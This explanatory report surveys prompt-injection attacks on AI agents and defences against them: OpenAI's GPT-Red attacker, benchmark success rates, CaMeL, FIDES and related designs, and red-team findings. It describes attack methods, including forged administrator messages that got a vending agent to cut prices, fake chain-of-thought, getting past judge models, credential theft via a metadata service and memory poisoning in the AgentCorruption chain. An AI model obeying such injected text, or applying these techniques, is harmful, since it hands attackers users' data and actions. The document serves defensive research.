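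In a smaller experiment, the team compared self-play with training against attackers that didn't learn. The defender trained through self-play became robust fastest and ended up the most robust, as measured on direct injections it hadn't trained on. The attacker's success rate fell each time the defender learned to resist its current trick and rose again when the attacker found another. The attacker used simple attempts to override the system's instructions early in training and more elaborate deceptions later.

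OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases because it trained GPT-Red to do what criminals want. By the end of training, GPT-Red could successfully attack nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5.

### How good the attacker is

Training against GPT-Red helps only if GPT-Red finds the weaknesses that capable outsiders would find. OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on scenarios recreated from a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). GPT-Red had not trained on any of these scenarios. Against GPT-5.1, it succeeded in 84% of them, and the human red-teamers succeeded in 13%.

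Part of this margin came from testing attacks on the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without querying GPT-5.1, and much better when it could test its drafts. GPT-Red, which could also test its drafts, did better still, even with the same number of queries. GPT-Red also did better in a separate test with ten data-theft scenarios against a coding agent. GPT-5.5 matched it on the easy scenarios but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones.

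GPT-Red also successfully attacked a live product, an Andon Labs agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. Its message included fabricated details that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect this kind of lie to keep working despite training.

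The best test of whether developers are ahead of outsiders is the fake reasoning attack, which OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought". An early version of OpenAI's attacker, GPT-Red, independently discovered the attack, which exploits an important weakness. But it doesn't seem to have done so much sooner than Ye and colleagues, a small academic team working on the attack at about the same time, and people were already using models that had the weakness.

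### How much harder GPT-5.6 is to hijack

OpenAI included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6, whose most capable version is called Sol. The paper reports that resistance to Fake Chain-of-Thought attacks rose from 5.2% on GPT-5.1 to 95.9% on GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that OpenAI largely fixed a serious known weakness, but the test was static. Its attacks came from an earlier attacking model, and nobody revised them for GPT-5.6.

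Attacks that differ from the training examples say more about unknown problems. Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and everything involving agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. The training clearly carried over to unfamiliar attacks, but the hardest of them still worked somewhere between one time in nine and almost half the time. (Scoring errors account for some of the apparent failures.)

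OpenAI's most impressive figure is 0.05%, the share of GPT-Red's direct injections that succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol. It is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts in environments held out from training. By the formula for repeated attempts, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts would be

1 − 0.9995^1000 ≈ 39%.

A failure rate of one in 2,000 can therefore still give a persistent attacker a reasonable chance. But the formula overstates the risk when a few environments account for most of the successes, and real results have fallen below it. In November 2025, a single strong attack from the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula predicts a 99% chance of success within 100 attempts, but the measured rate was 63%.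 The 39% estimate could also be too low, because it is based on GPT-Red's average, and an attacker with a new technique might do much better than GPT-Red.

A bigger limitation is that the 0.05% rate covers only direct injections, while the stranger who emails Maria needs an indirect one. In August 2026 OpenAI added results for both to GPT-5.6's system card, the developer's published report on the model's testing. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect injections succeeded against Sol in 3.77% of attempts, about 75 times the direct rate. At that rate, 18 independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of at least one success.

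The two tests also used different tasks, so the attack's route may not explain the whole gap. Wallace and colleagues, who report the indirect rate of 3.77%, note that they tested without the system-level protections a real attacker would face. For a company that wants an agent to read strangers' email, that rate is still more relevant than the 0.05%.

### Comparing the developers' figures

Anthropic and Google also report large gains, often on an indirect-injection benchmark built by Gray Swan. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, released in July. The chance of an attacker succeeding within 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Because both models faced the same benchmark with the same number of attempts, this is good evidence of progress. The table lists this result with other figures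 from 2026. A dash marks a detail missing from the public accounts cited here.

| Model | Attacker or test | Attempts | Safeguards outside the model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, direct injections | Average per attempt | — | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect injections | Average per attempt | Off | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark, reported by Anthropic | Up to 15 | — | 20.0% |
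| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan benchmark, reported by Anthropic | Up to 15 | — | 16.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | — | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | Up to 15 | — | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test, 129 scenarios | — | On | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test, 129 scenarios | — | Off | 3.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan benchmark, reported by Google | — | — | 0.7% |
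| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan benchmark, reported by Google | — | — | 0% |

Only the three results for up to 15 attempts can be ranked, and Opus 5 is well ahead of Muse Spark and GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's figures, which come from Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026), are hard to compare with these because the number of attempts is missing. Argon is less resistant than Opus 5 if its 0.7% is for a single attempt, but more resistant if it is for 15. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the GPT-Red tests on another company's model, so those figures are mainly useful for comparing OpenAI's own models.

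The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the browser results. Its title is based on the 0% attack success rate that Anthropic obtained with its additional safeguards on. Without them, the rate for Opus 5 was 3.7%, higher than the 0.93% for the cheaper Sonnet 5. The 3.7% is presumably a share of attempts, since no whole number of the 129 scenarios gives that percentage. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and also measured the percentage of attacks that worked.

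The 0% also has a margin of error. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the situations users meet, a true success rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. But they aren't, and attackers will look for situations the testers left out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions about alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and the same applies here.

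Comparisons over time can mislead even when all the results come from one developer. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a coding environment produced no successes. By May, an adaptive attacker built by Gray Swan succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against the newer Opus 4.8 on coding tasks, or 2.09% with safeguards, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. The newer model may have been more vulnerable, but a stronger attacker seems at least as likely to explain the difference.

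Attack success also depends heavily on the kind of task. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, VentureBeat reported. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A company whose agent clicks through websites would therefore learn very little from the 0% attack success rate for coding.

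Some later results come without percentages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card, but is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes the summary of Google's safety report as saying that the model resisted attacks "in most test scenarios". He rates its resistance as world class, but complains that Google switched between older models for comparison so that Argon always came out ahead.

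### Does the training cover what outsiders will try?

Developers choose the attackers that their models train against, and usually the ones they report results for, so those results may not hold against other attackers. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 Sol as its most robust model, but it scored about the same as GPT-5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, a test OpenAI didn't choose. According to Anthropic, a competitor, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 20.8% against GPT-5.5.

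One possible explanation is that Anthropic chose this benchmark and might not have published a comparison that made its own model look bad. Another is that OpenAI had also used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train GPT-5.5, so the older score may already have included some of the benefit. The benchmark may also include tasks that GPT-Red covers poorly. For example, it tests graphical computer use, and Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that use images.

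Whatever the explanation, the 20.0% is hard to reconcile with a general claim that outsiders are falling behind. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks from the public competition when OpenAI reran them, so a model can resist every attack in a fixed set and still do poorly on another test. The same caution applies to Google, since Kurakin and colleagues' automated attackers eventually beat Gemini 4 Argon in 34 of 100 scenarios.

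Wallace and colleagues say that although GPT-Red outperforms human red-teamers overall, people may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that it misses. It has had less training on images, jailbreaks and attacks that develop over several turns of conversation. Its training rules also let it alter only one tool response or a small set of files in a given task, whereas a criminal could send Maria an innocent email on Monday, share a document on Tuesday and rely on the agent to combine them. OpenAI therefore plans to keep using human and outside red-teamers alongside GPT-Red.

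This limits how much self-play can prove. It is very good at searching the situations its designers describe, and much of the past failure of defences came from not searching those situations thoroughly. But an attacker needs only one situation the designers left out. Testing whether developers are faster would require measuring how often outsiders find such a situation and how long the developer then takes to train a fix. The falling success rates of GPT-Red's own attacks can't show this, because they cover only the attacks GPT-Red generates.

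### Who gets the benefit

Training a model to resist attacks protects only the people who use that model, and many agents run on cheaper or older ones. Within a single company, though, the gains can spread quickly to cheaper models. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's budget model, largely matched the company's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). It was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly because of graphical computer use.

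Results for OpenAI's models are mixed. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, the less capable versions of GPT-5.6, Terra (3.32% attack success rate) and Luna (2.94%), did slightly better than Sol. In Anthropic's results on the Gray Swan benchmark, Sol did better than the other versions. Price and general ability are therefore poor guides to resistance, and a buyer would need results for the particular model and task.

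Users of older models don't benefit from better training until they upgrade. When Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on other GPT models, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. Other developers can't train against GPT-Red because OpenAI keeps it private, and few of them could afford a training run of that size. An attacker who sends the same malicious email to thousands of companies doesn't need to beat Opus 5 if enough recipients use weaker models.

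The developers with the best scores don't rely on training alone. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* explains that because "no detector catches every injection attempt", fixed rules outside the model restrict which web addresses Gemini can open or send information to.

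## The case for security built around the model

Google's rules about web addresses hold even when an injection has fooled Gemini, and some researchers think agents should get most of their protection from limits like these. They can agree with David C that a model is an inherently confusable deputy and still deny that the whole system is one, because ordinary software can decide which of a confused model's requests to carry out.

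A model trained to resist attacks has to withstand every wording an attacker tries. A rule enforced outside the model, such as one that stops the payroll file from leaving the company, applies regardless of wording, so an attacker gains nothing by rewriting the text. The main disagreement is over how much useful work an agent can still do under such rules.

### Two rules about combining powers

The simplest rules concern which powers one agent should hold at the same time. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining three:

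- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images could reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data

Maria's agent has all three, since it opens company files, reads strangers' mail and sends messages. Removing any one would have prevented the theft. Willison observes that when researchers report such an attack, the vendor usually fixes it by blocking the way the data gets out. But vendors can't do this for users who combine the three themselves, which is easy with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open standard for connecting models to tools and data.

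Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a requirement. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse injections reliably, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three in one session must not run autonomously. At a minimum, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise it. Maria could therefore have an agent that reads mail only from people she trusts, or one that reads all her mail but cannot access anything sensitive. She could also have one that reads all her mail and opens company files, but sends mail only to trusted recipients or after she has checked the draft.

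The two rules differ mainly in the third item. Meta's version includes "changing state", such as deleting a file or making a payment. Willison's trifecta leaves out these actions because it is only about stolen data. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) praised Meta for including them but objected that its diagram marks the combination of A and C as safe. He pointed out that an agent that reads untrusted text (A) and can change state (C) may do harm without any private data.

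How serious this gap is depends on what counts as a "sensitive system". If an agent can delete the company's files, it arguably already has property B, so the rule applies. An agent with only a web browser could still fill in forms on other people's sites at an attacker's request. Meta says the rule isn't sufficient against threats such as spam, or against the less serious consequences of injection.

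Both rules are blunt because they treat the agent as a whole. Maria wants an assistant that reads her mail, looks things up and replies, which requires all three properties, and Meta concedes that some of the most wanted uses don't fit the restrictions. More elaborate designs let an agent keep all three but control which data can reach which action.

### How CaMeL sends a document

The best-known of these designs is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains it partly through an example from the paper. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. Suppose an attacker can edit those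 notes.

A first model, called the privileged model, sees the user's request and nothing else. From this it writes a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python. In simplified form, the program would be:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
address  = ask_isolated_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
title    = ask_isolated_model("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
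document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The rest happens as the program runs:

1. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the notes without showing them to the privileged model.
2. A second, isolated model reads the notes and answers the two questions. It has no tools, and its answer to the first question must have the form of an email address.
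3. The interpreter attaches tags to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. Because the address came from the notes, it counts as untrusted too.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. Fetching the notes is always allowed. Sending the email is allowed if the recipient is someone the user already trusts, and otherwise the interpreter can ask the user.

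If the attacker adds an instruction to forward the payroll file, nothing happens, because the program has no such step and the model that reads the instruction can't call any tools. If the attacker replaces Bob's address with their own, the last line of the program tries to send the document there, but the policy check stops it.

The tags are CaMeL's main addition to the "dual LLM" pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, a privileged model plans and an isolated one reads, but nothing records where each value came from. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that the replaced address would get through under that pattern. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formalises the weakness with a similar case, in which an injection makes the isolated model copy private notes into a reply that the plan then sends. The same plan with CaMeL-style tags passes the paper's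 security test. Tagging each value resembles Hardy's remedy for the confused compiler, which was to make each reference to a file carry its own permission.

### What CaMeL guarantees

Text that the agent reads can't add an action to the plan, and data can't go to a recipient the policy forbids. Both guarantees hold even if nobody recognises the attack, but they have several gaps.

The isolated model's answers may still be wrong. In David C's recruitment example, text in a CV could lead the isolated model to give it top marks, and the program would pass the score on to the recruiter. Altered meeting notes could name a confidential document instead of the one Bob wanted. Bob is a trusted recipient, so a policy that checks only the address would allow the email. The policy would also have to check whether Bob may read that document.

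A user's request can also give an attacker control of the agent. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with the policy checks switched off, the privileged model wrote a program that took instructions from the file and ran the matching tools. The program complied with the rule that the plan must come from the user's request alone, but it let an attacker who controlled the file choose the actions. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack.

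The program's choices can also leak information. Suppose the program does one thing if the isolated model answers yes and another if it answers no. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that an injection can make the answer depend on a secret, so that the choice of branch reveals it. CaMeL-style tags don't catch this if they track only data and not branching. A single yes or no is too little to steal a payroll file, but it could reveal whether a particular person is on it.

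Branching matters more for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents, whose plans have to anticipate whatever might appear on the screen. The average plan had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 tool calls and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks. A model decided 24 of the 40 branches by interpreting the situation, and at each of those, text on the screen might steer the agent between steps already in the plan.

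A few cases seem beyond any design that tracks where data came from. If Maria tells her agent to pay whatever an invoice says, and an attacker has altered the invoice, the agent follows her instructions by paying the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues exclude this kind of payment from the threats CaMeL is meant to stop. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that four independently built systems had the same few remaining failures, and concludes that these are a limit of the whole approach. This agrees with Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's point that some attacks rely on false claims rather than disguised orders.

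### FIDES and the six design patterns

CaMeL's privileged model must write its program before the agent retrieves any data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible Microsoft system that chooses each step after the previous one returns its result, as an ordinary agent does.

In FIDES, every piece of data carries an integrity label, which records whether it is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. Data derived from several sources is untrusted if any source was, and only people allowed to read all the sources may read it. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email, including a preview of the quarterly sales figures from Priya and a question about them from Marco. Once the agent has read both messages, only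 Alex is allowed to read a reply based on them, so the agent can't send one to Marco without approval.

FIDES stores untrusted data in variables that the planning model can't read, because reading the data directly would quickly stop the agent from doing anything important. Suppose a user wants a calendar event created if any recent email asks for a meeting. The planning model can have an isolated model check the emails and answer only yes or no. An attacker may be able to make the answer wrong but can't fit an instruction into it, so a policy can reasonably let the agent act on it. A second query then extracts the meeting details without showing them to the planning model.

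Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o and a static attack. By their count, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks, and none against FIDES with policy checks. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against the full version of FIDES, which the researchers judged to be errors. Adding policy checks to the ordinary agent also stopped every attack. Hiding data mainly helps the agent finish its work despite the checks.

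Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the opposite end and ask which agents developers can already build safely. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. They offer six patterns:

- An action selector picks from a fixed menu, such as looking up a customer's last order, and never sees the results. Outside text can't reach the model, which also means that the model can't react to anything it finds.
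- Plan-then-execute fixes the list of actions before the agent reads anything. A malicious calendar entry can't add an action, but it can change the contents of the schedule that the agent emails to the user's boss.
- Map-reduce gives each document to a separate isolated model that may return only a restricted answer, such as whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file can affect only how the agent treats that one file, but the job has to divide up in this way.
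- The dual LLM pattern is Willison's.
- Code-then-execute is the pattern behind CaMeL.
- Context minimisation deletes the user's message once the agent has turned it into, say, a database query. A customer then can't use the message to talk a sales chatbot into a discount, but the chatbot can't refer back to it when it writes the reply.

All six design patterns make agents less general. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. Even a narrow agent needs care, because if its plan allows only finding and moving files, an injection could still get it to find sensitive files and copy them to a public drive.

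### What isolation costs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little usefulness under these patterns, because the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on what a stranger wrote. Other tasks can't be planned without reading outside text. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of actions depends on data the agent hasn't seen yet. The table gives the share of tasks that depend on such data in each of the four simulated workplaces, and the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed when not under attack.

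| Workplace | Tasks that depend on unseen data | No defence | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 5.0% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The losses have at least two causes. FIDES completed far fewer travel tasks than the undefended agent, even though few of those tasks depend on unseen data. Much of this gap came from GPT-4o's poor handling of hidden variables, since switching to OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised the completion rate from 41% to 68%. In banking, many of the failures were by design. Some tasks require the agent to read a file and then schedule a payment or change the user's details as the file directs, which the policy exists to forbid. Even a better model can't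 complete those tasks unless someone relaxes the policy.

CaMeL seems to reduce an agent's usefulness more. Zhang and Lu (*ATrust*, 2026) reran it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. It stopped every attack, compared with a 46.7% attack success rate against the undefended agent, but the share of tasks completed fell from 70.9% to 33.9%. When *SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL, none of 629 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Both papers present rival defences, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL's published code, so a team that knew the system well might have got better results. But the two reruns agree closely, and *The LLMbda Calculus* also found that usefulness collapsed once the policy checks were on.

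Better models may not solve this. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents that exchange data, found smaller overall losses with the strongest models. But in Zhang and Lu's tests, the largest loss was on Kimi-K2.5, the model that completed the most tasks without a defence. CaMeL reduced its completion rate from 90.1% to 43.5%. The benchmark's ready-made attacks had succeeded only 8.3% of the time against the undefended model, so a company would give up more than half of its agent's useful work to prevent attacks that seldom worked. Adaptive attackers would probably have succeeded more often, which would make CaMeL's guarantee worth more than this comparison suggests.

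The worst results come from AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with 60 longer tasks in shopping, daily life and software development. The agent often needs instructions from outside sources, such as a website that sends a code it must enter to log in. CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the five models that Zhang and Lu tried. Isolation can therefore prevent an agent from completing any tasks when it has to find out what to do along the way, though the loss can be modest when the user's request already settles this.

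### Narrower tasks, human approval and adjustable trust

Defenders of these designs have three main replies. The first is to choose narrower tasks, since a booking assistant or an invoice sorter can do valuable work under strict limits. This is a good answer for a company that knows what it wants from an agent, but it is less helpful to people like Maria, who use an assistant because they can't predict what will arrive in the inbox. An author at the security firm Sophos adds in an SC Media article that pilot projects fail when companies constrain their agents so much that the agents stop being effective.

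Another reply is to ask a person when a policy would block something. Approval requests have a poor record, as Anthropic's study of paid testers showed. Microsoft argues that information-flow control improves them because the agent asks only when a check fails and can show where the untrusted data came from or who would gain access to the information. People may well read requests more carefully when there are fewer of them. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that even a vigilant user could miss data hidden in an email as invisible characters, and that ordinary users can't judge most computer commands.

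People also have to write the policies. Debenedetti and colleagues list this among CaMeL's main limitations, and Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says it makes him nervous because he struggles with such policies himself. *Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that enforces a policy while the model is still composing its tool call. Adaptive attacks against it never succeeded when the policy was accurate, but the system can't correct a policy that permits the wrong thing. The paper also tests policies that an LLM derives from the user's request. This saves human effort, but security then depends again on a model that can make mistakes.

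The third reply is to adjust trust as the task proceeds. Zhang and Lu's ATrust, from November 2026, initially trusts only the user's request. After each tool call, a small trained model divides the result into pieces and selects the ones the task needs, given everything admitted so far. The agent uses the admitted pieces to plan its next step. If the task needs a login code, the model admits it, but it should exclude an order to forward the payroll file because that is irrelevant to the task. The table shows Zhang and Lu's results with GPT-4o, including those for AuthGraph, an earlier system-level defence.

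| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attack success rate | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDyn attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 46.7% | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 33.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AuthGraph | 76.0% | 1.0% | 51.0% | 2.0% |
| ATrust | 79.1% | 1.2% | 63.3% | 4.4% |

ATrust completed more tasks than the undefended agent, apparently because removing irrelevant text also helps the model focus. It increased the amount of text the agent processed by only 9% to 16%. On these figures, there is almost no trade-off between security and usefulness.

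But the attacks in the table were static, and ATrust uses a model to select what to admit. An attacker can therefore try to manipulate that model, which CaMeL's design had prevented. Zhang and Lu tested this on AgentDyn with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, where the original attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time. Attacks revised by another LLM succeeded 8.3% of the time, and adding a sentence saying that the sources were trusted and useful raised the rate to 12.1%. That is still far below the 50.2% for the undefended agent, but these attackers were fairly weak by the standards of Nasr and colleagues or GPT-Red. ATrust also selects for relevance, not truth, so a forged approval that fits the task would presumably be admitted.

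ATrust is therefore closer to a trained filter than to a fixed limit, and its results are weak evidence on whether a system can have both a guarantee and broad usefulness. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that a system called Randori came close to having both on AgentDojo, with near-perfect security and no loss of usefulness. The same result would be more convincing on tasks like AgentDyn's, where the agent needs instructions from outside.

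### Who uses these designs

The August 2026 SC Media article reported that no mainstream harness had adopted CaMeL or the dual LLM pattern, and named Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. The article seems to have appeared on Sophos' own site by May, as *Inside the lethal trifecta*, so its claim may already have been out of date when SC Media published it.

Microsoft released FIDES on 20 May 2026 as part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). The release includes labels, policy checks and an isolated model modelled on the dual LLM pattern. Microsoft also worked with GitHub to add information-flow control to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs from the command line. The control is meant to stop attacks like one researchers demonstrated in 2025, in which a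 stranger's post in a public code repository got an agent to publish material from a private one. The policy lets the agent read both repositories but prevents it from posting in public once it has done so.

Both releases are experimental, and developers or users have to switch them on. The Copilot version covers only some tools from GitHub's own MCP server. At least one mainstream harness now offers such a design, but none appears to use it by default. Simpler limits outside the model, such as Google's restrictions on web addresses and the sandboxes that confine many coding agents to certain files, are much more common.

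The limitations Microsoft lists may explain why adoption is slow. Developers must label each source of data, and Agent Framework treats any tool they forget to label as trusted and public, so an oversight removes the protection without warning. Microsoft is considering the opposite default, which would be safer but would block more legitimate work until developers had labelled everything. In addition, once an untrusted message enters the agent's context, everything later in the run counts as untrusted unless the developer removes the message. An agent that reads email would reach that state almost immediately, and would then have to ask for approval before most of the actions that make it useful.

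## The case that known precautions are skipped because speed pays

Few companies use CaMeL and FIDES, which is unsurprising for such recent designs, but many agents also lack protections that other software has had for decades, such as login checks, restricted accounts and firewalls. Some security engineers think these omissions account for much of the danger. If they are right, much of the gap between security and deployment could be closed without new research. The usual explanation for the omissions is that companies gain more from releasing an agent quickly than they lose from releasing it unprotected. The evidence for this explanation is less direct than the evidence that basic controls are missing, which is strong.

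### What testers find when they attack agents

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of tests by the company's AI Red Team, on agents ranging from simple coding tools to assistants that are always on. When the team could exploit an agent, it usually found the same four failures, whichever harness the agent used:

- The agent had no access control of its own. Several agents held individual users' credentials but answered anyone on the internal network, so one employee could use another's access.
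- Its tools could run arbitrary code. Developers like to give agents a command line because it replaces many separate tools, but anyone who can influence the model's output may then be able to run commands too. Even a tool that only writes files can be enough, if another program later executes one of those files.
- It could connect to any outside address. An attacker could send data out, or open a direct connection to the machine and stop working through the model.
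- It could read secrets stored in plain text. The team found passwords and access tokens in settings files, command histories and code repositories.

The most common precaution the team met was a system prompt telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model judging inputs or outputs. The team got past these by claiming to be administrators, leading the agent on in small steps, or hiding the harmful action in ordinary work. For example, a judging model tends to approve installing a software package because developers constantly need to do so, but a malicious package can run whatever its creator wants.

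Limits outside the model worked better. NVIDIA's testers found that agents were much harder to attack when they ignored unauthorised users. When an agent couldn't make outside connections, the testers had to do everything through the model, which was slower and less reliable because the model sometimes began refusing. Even so, the testers often got credentials by asking for them in the chat.

NVIDIA doesn't report how many agents it tested or how many had each failure, so its findings can't show how common the failures are. It also recommends its own sandbox, among others. But a team at IBM found similar problems in two proprietary products it tested in 2025. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many agent vulnerabilities are "not fundamentally novel".

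One of the two products was an assistant that helps developers fix bugs reported on GitHub, a site that hosts code. Anyone who could file a bug report could hide instructions in it. The assistant could run only commands on an approved list, but two of those commands had little-known features for starting other programs. The testers used these features to take control of the container, the supposedly isolated environment the assistant ran in. From there they could reach stored copies of other repositories that used the assistant.

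The IBM team asked the developers what protection they had relied on, and the developers answered that a user who tags a report for the assistant is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But the testers could make their instructions invisible to that user. The developers also assumed that cloud infrastructure safe enough for their earlier applications would be safe enough for an agent. The other product, a platform for building agents, let users run unrestricted code because its developers saw it as a playground and expected users to add safeguards later. These answers suggest that developers skip precautions because of mistaken assumptions as well as haste.

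Some flaws in agents don't involve the model. The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) reports that agent software from three companies would carry out a tool call without checking that a model had produced it. On the agent service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), a logged-in user could put a forged tool call in a message, and the harness would run it. Hardening the model would not have helped, because the model never saw the message. AWS (2026) fixed the flaw with an ordinary input check that makes its servers reject such messages. The attacker could use only the tools that the customer had given the agent, so giving it fewer tools limited the possible damage.

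### How one chatbot could reach a company's other agents

AgentCorruption, a chain of flaws that the security firm Zenity Labs made public in October 2026, is the clearest example of a deceived model combined with weak ordinary security. It affected Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which Zenity Labs' *Inside the Agent Stack* describes as a managed service for building and running agents on AWS.

Suppose a shop runs two agents on AgentCore. One is a public chatbot that answers customers' questions, and the other is an internal agent that issues refunds and can log in to the payment system. According to Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026), an article on an Italian technology blog, the attack would go as follows:

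1. The attacker asks the chatbot to fetch a certain internal address. The chatbot has a tool for fetching web pages, perhaps so that it can consult a help site, and it complies.
2. The address belongs to the metadata service, which supplies programs on the machine with temporary credentials. The service returns the chatbot's own credentials, and the chatbot shows them to the attacker.
3. The attacker now uses the credentials directly, without the chatbot. They carry the permissions of the chatbot's "role", and AgentCore's default role lets any agent find and call the other agents in the same account and region (one of the geographical areas into which AWS divides its service).
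4. The role also lets the attacker read the refund agent's conversations, download its source code and open the passwords it uses.
5. The attacker writes an instruction into the refund agent's long-term memory, telling it to forward future conversations. The agent keeps doing so even after the attacker loses the original access.

The attacker manipulated a model at the beginning, when the chatbot fetched the address, and again at the end, when the refund agent acted on its altered memory. The steps in between worked because of permissive defaults. The metadata service answered a request that should have been harder to send, and the chatbot's role included permissions that no help chatbot needs. With a narrower role, the same manipulation would have given the attacker access to little beyond the chatbot's own data.

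Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the default roles to Amazon on 17 November 2025, more than a month before Zenity reported its own findings on 25 December. Unit 42 said that a toolkit for setting up AgentCore gave each agent access to all the others in the account. To read another agent's memory, an attacker also needed its identifier, which is hard to guess. But the role let the attacker download the other agent's program files, which contained the identifier.

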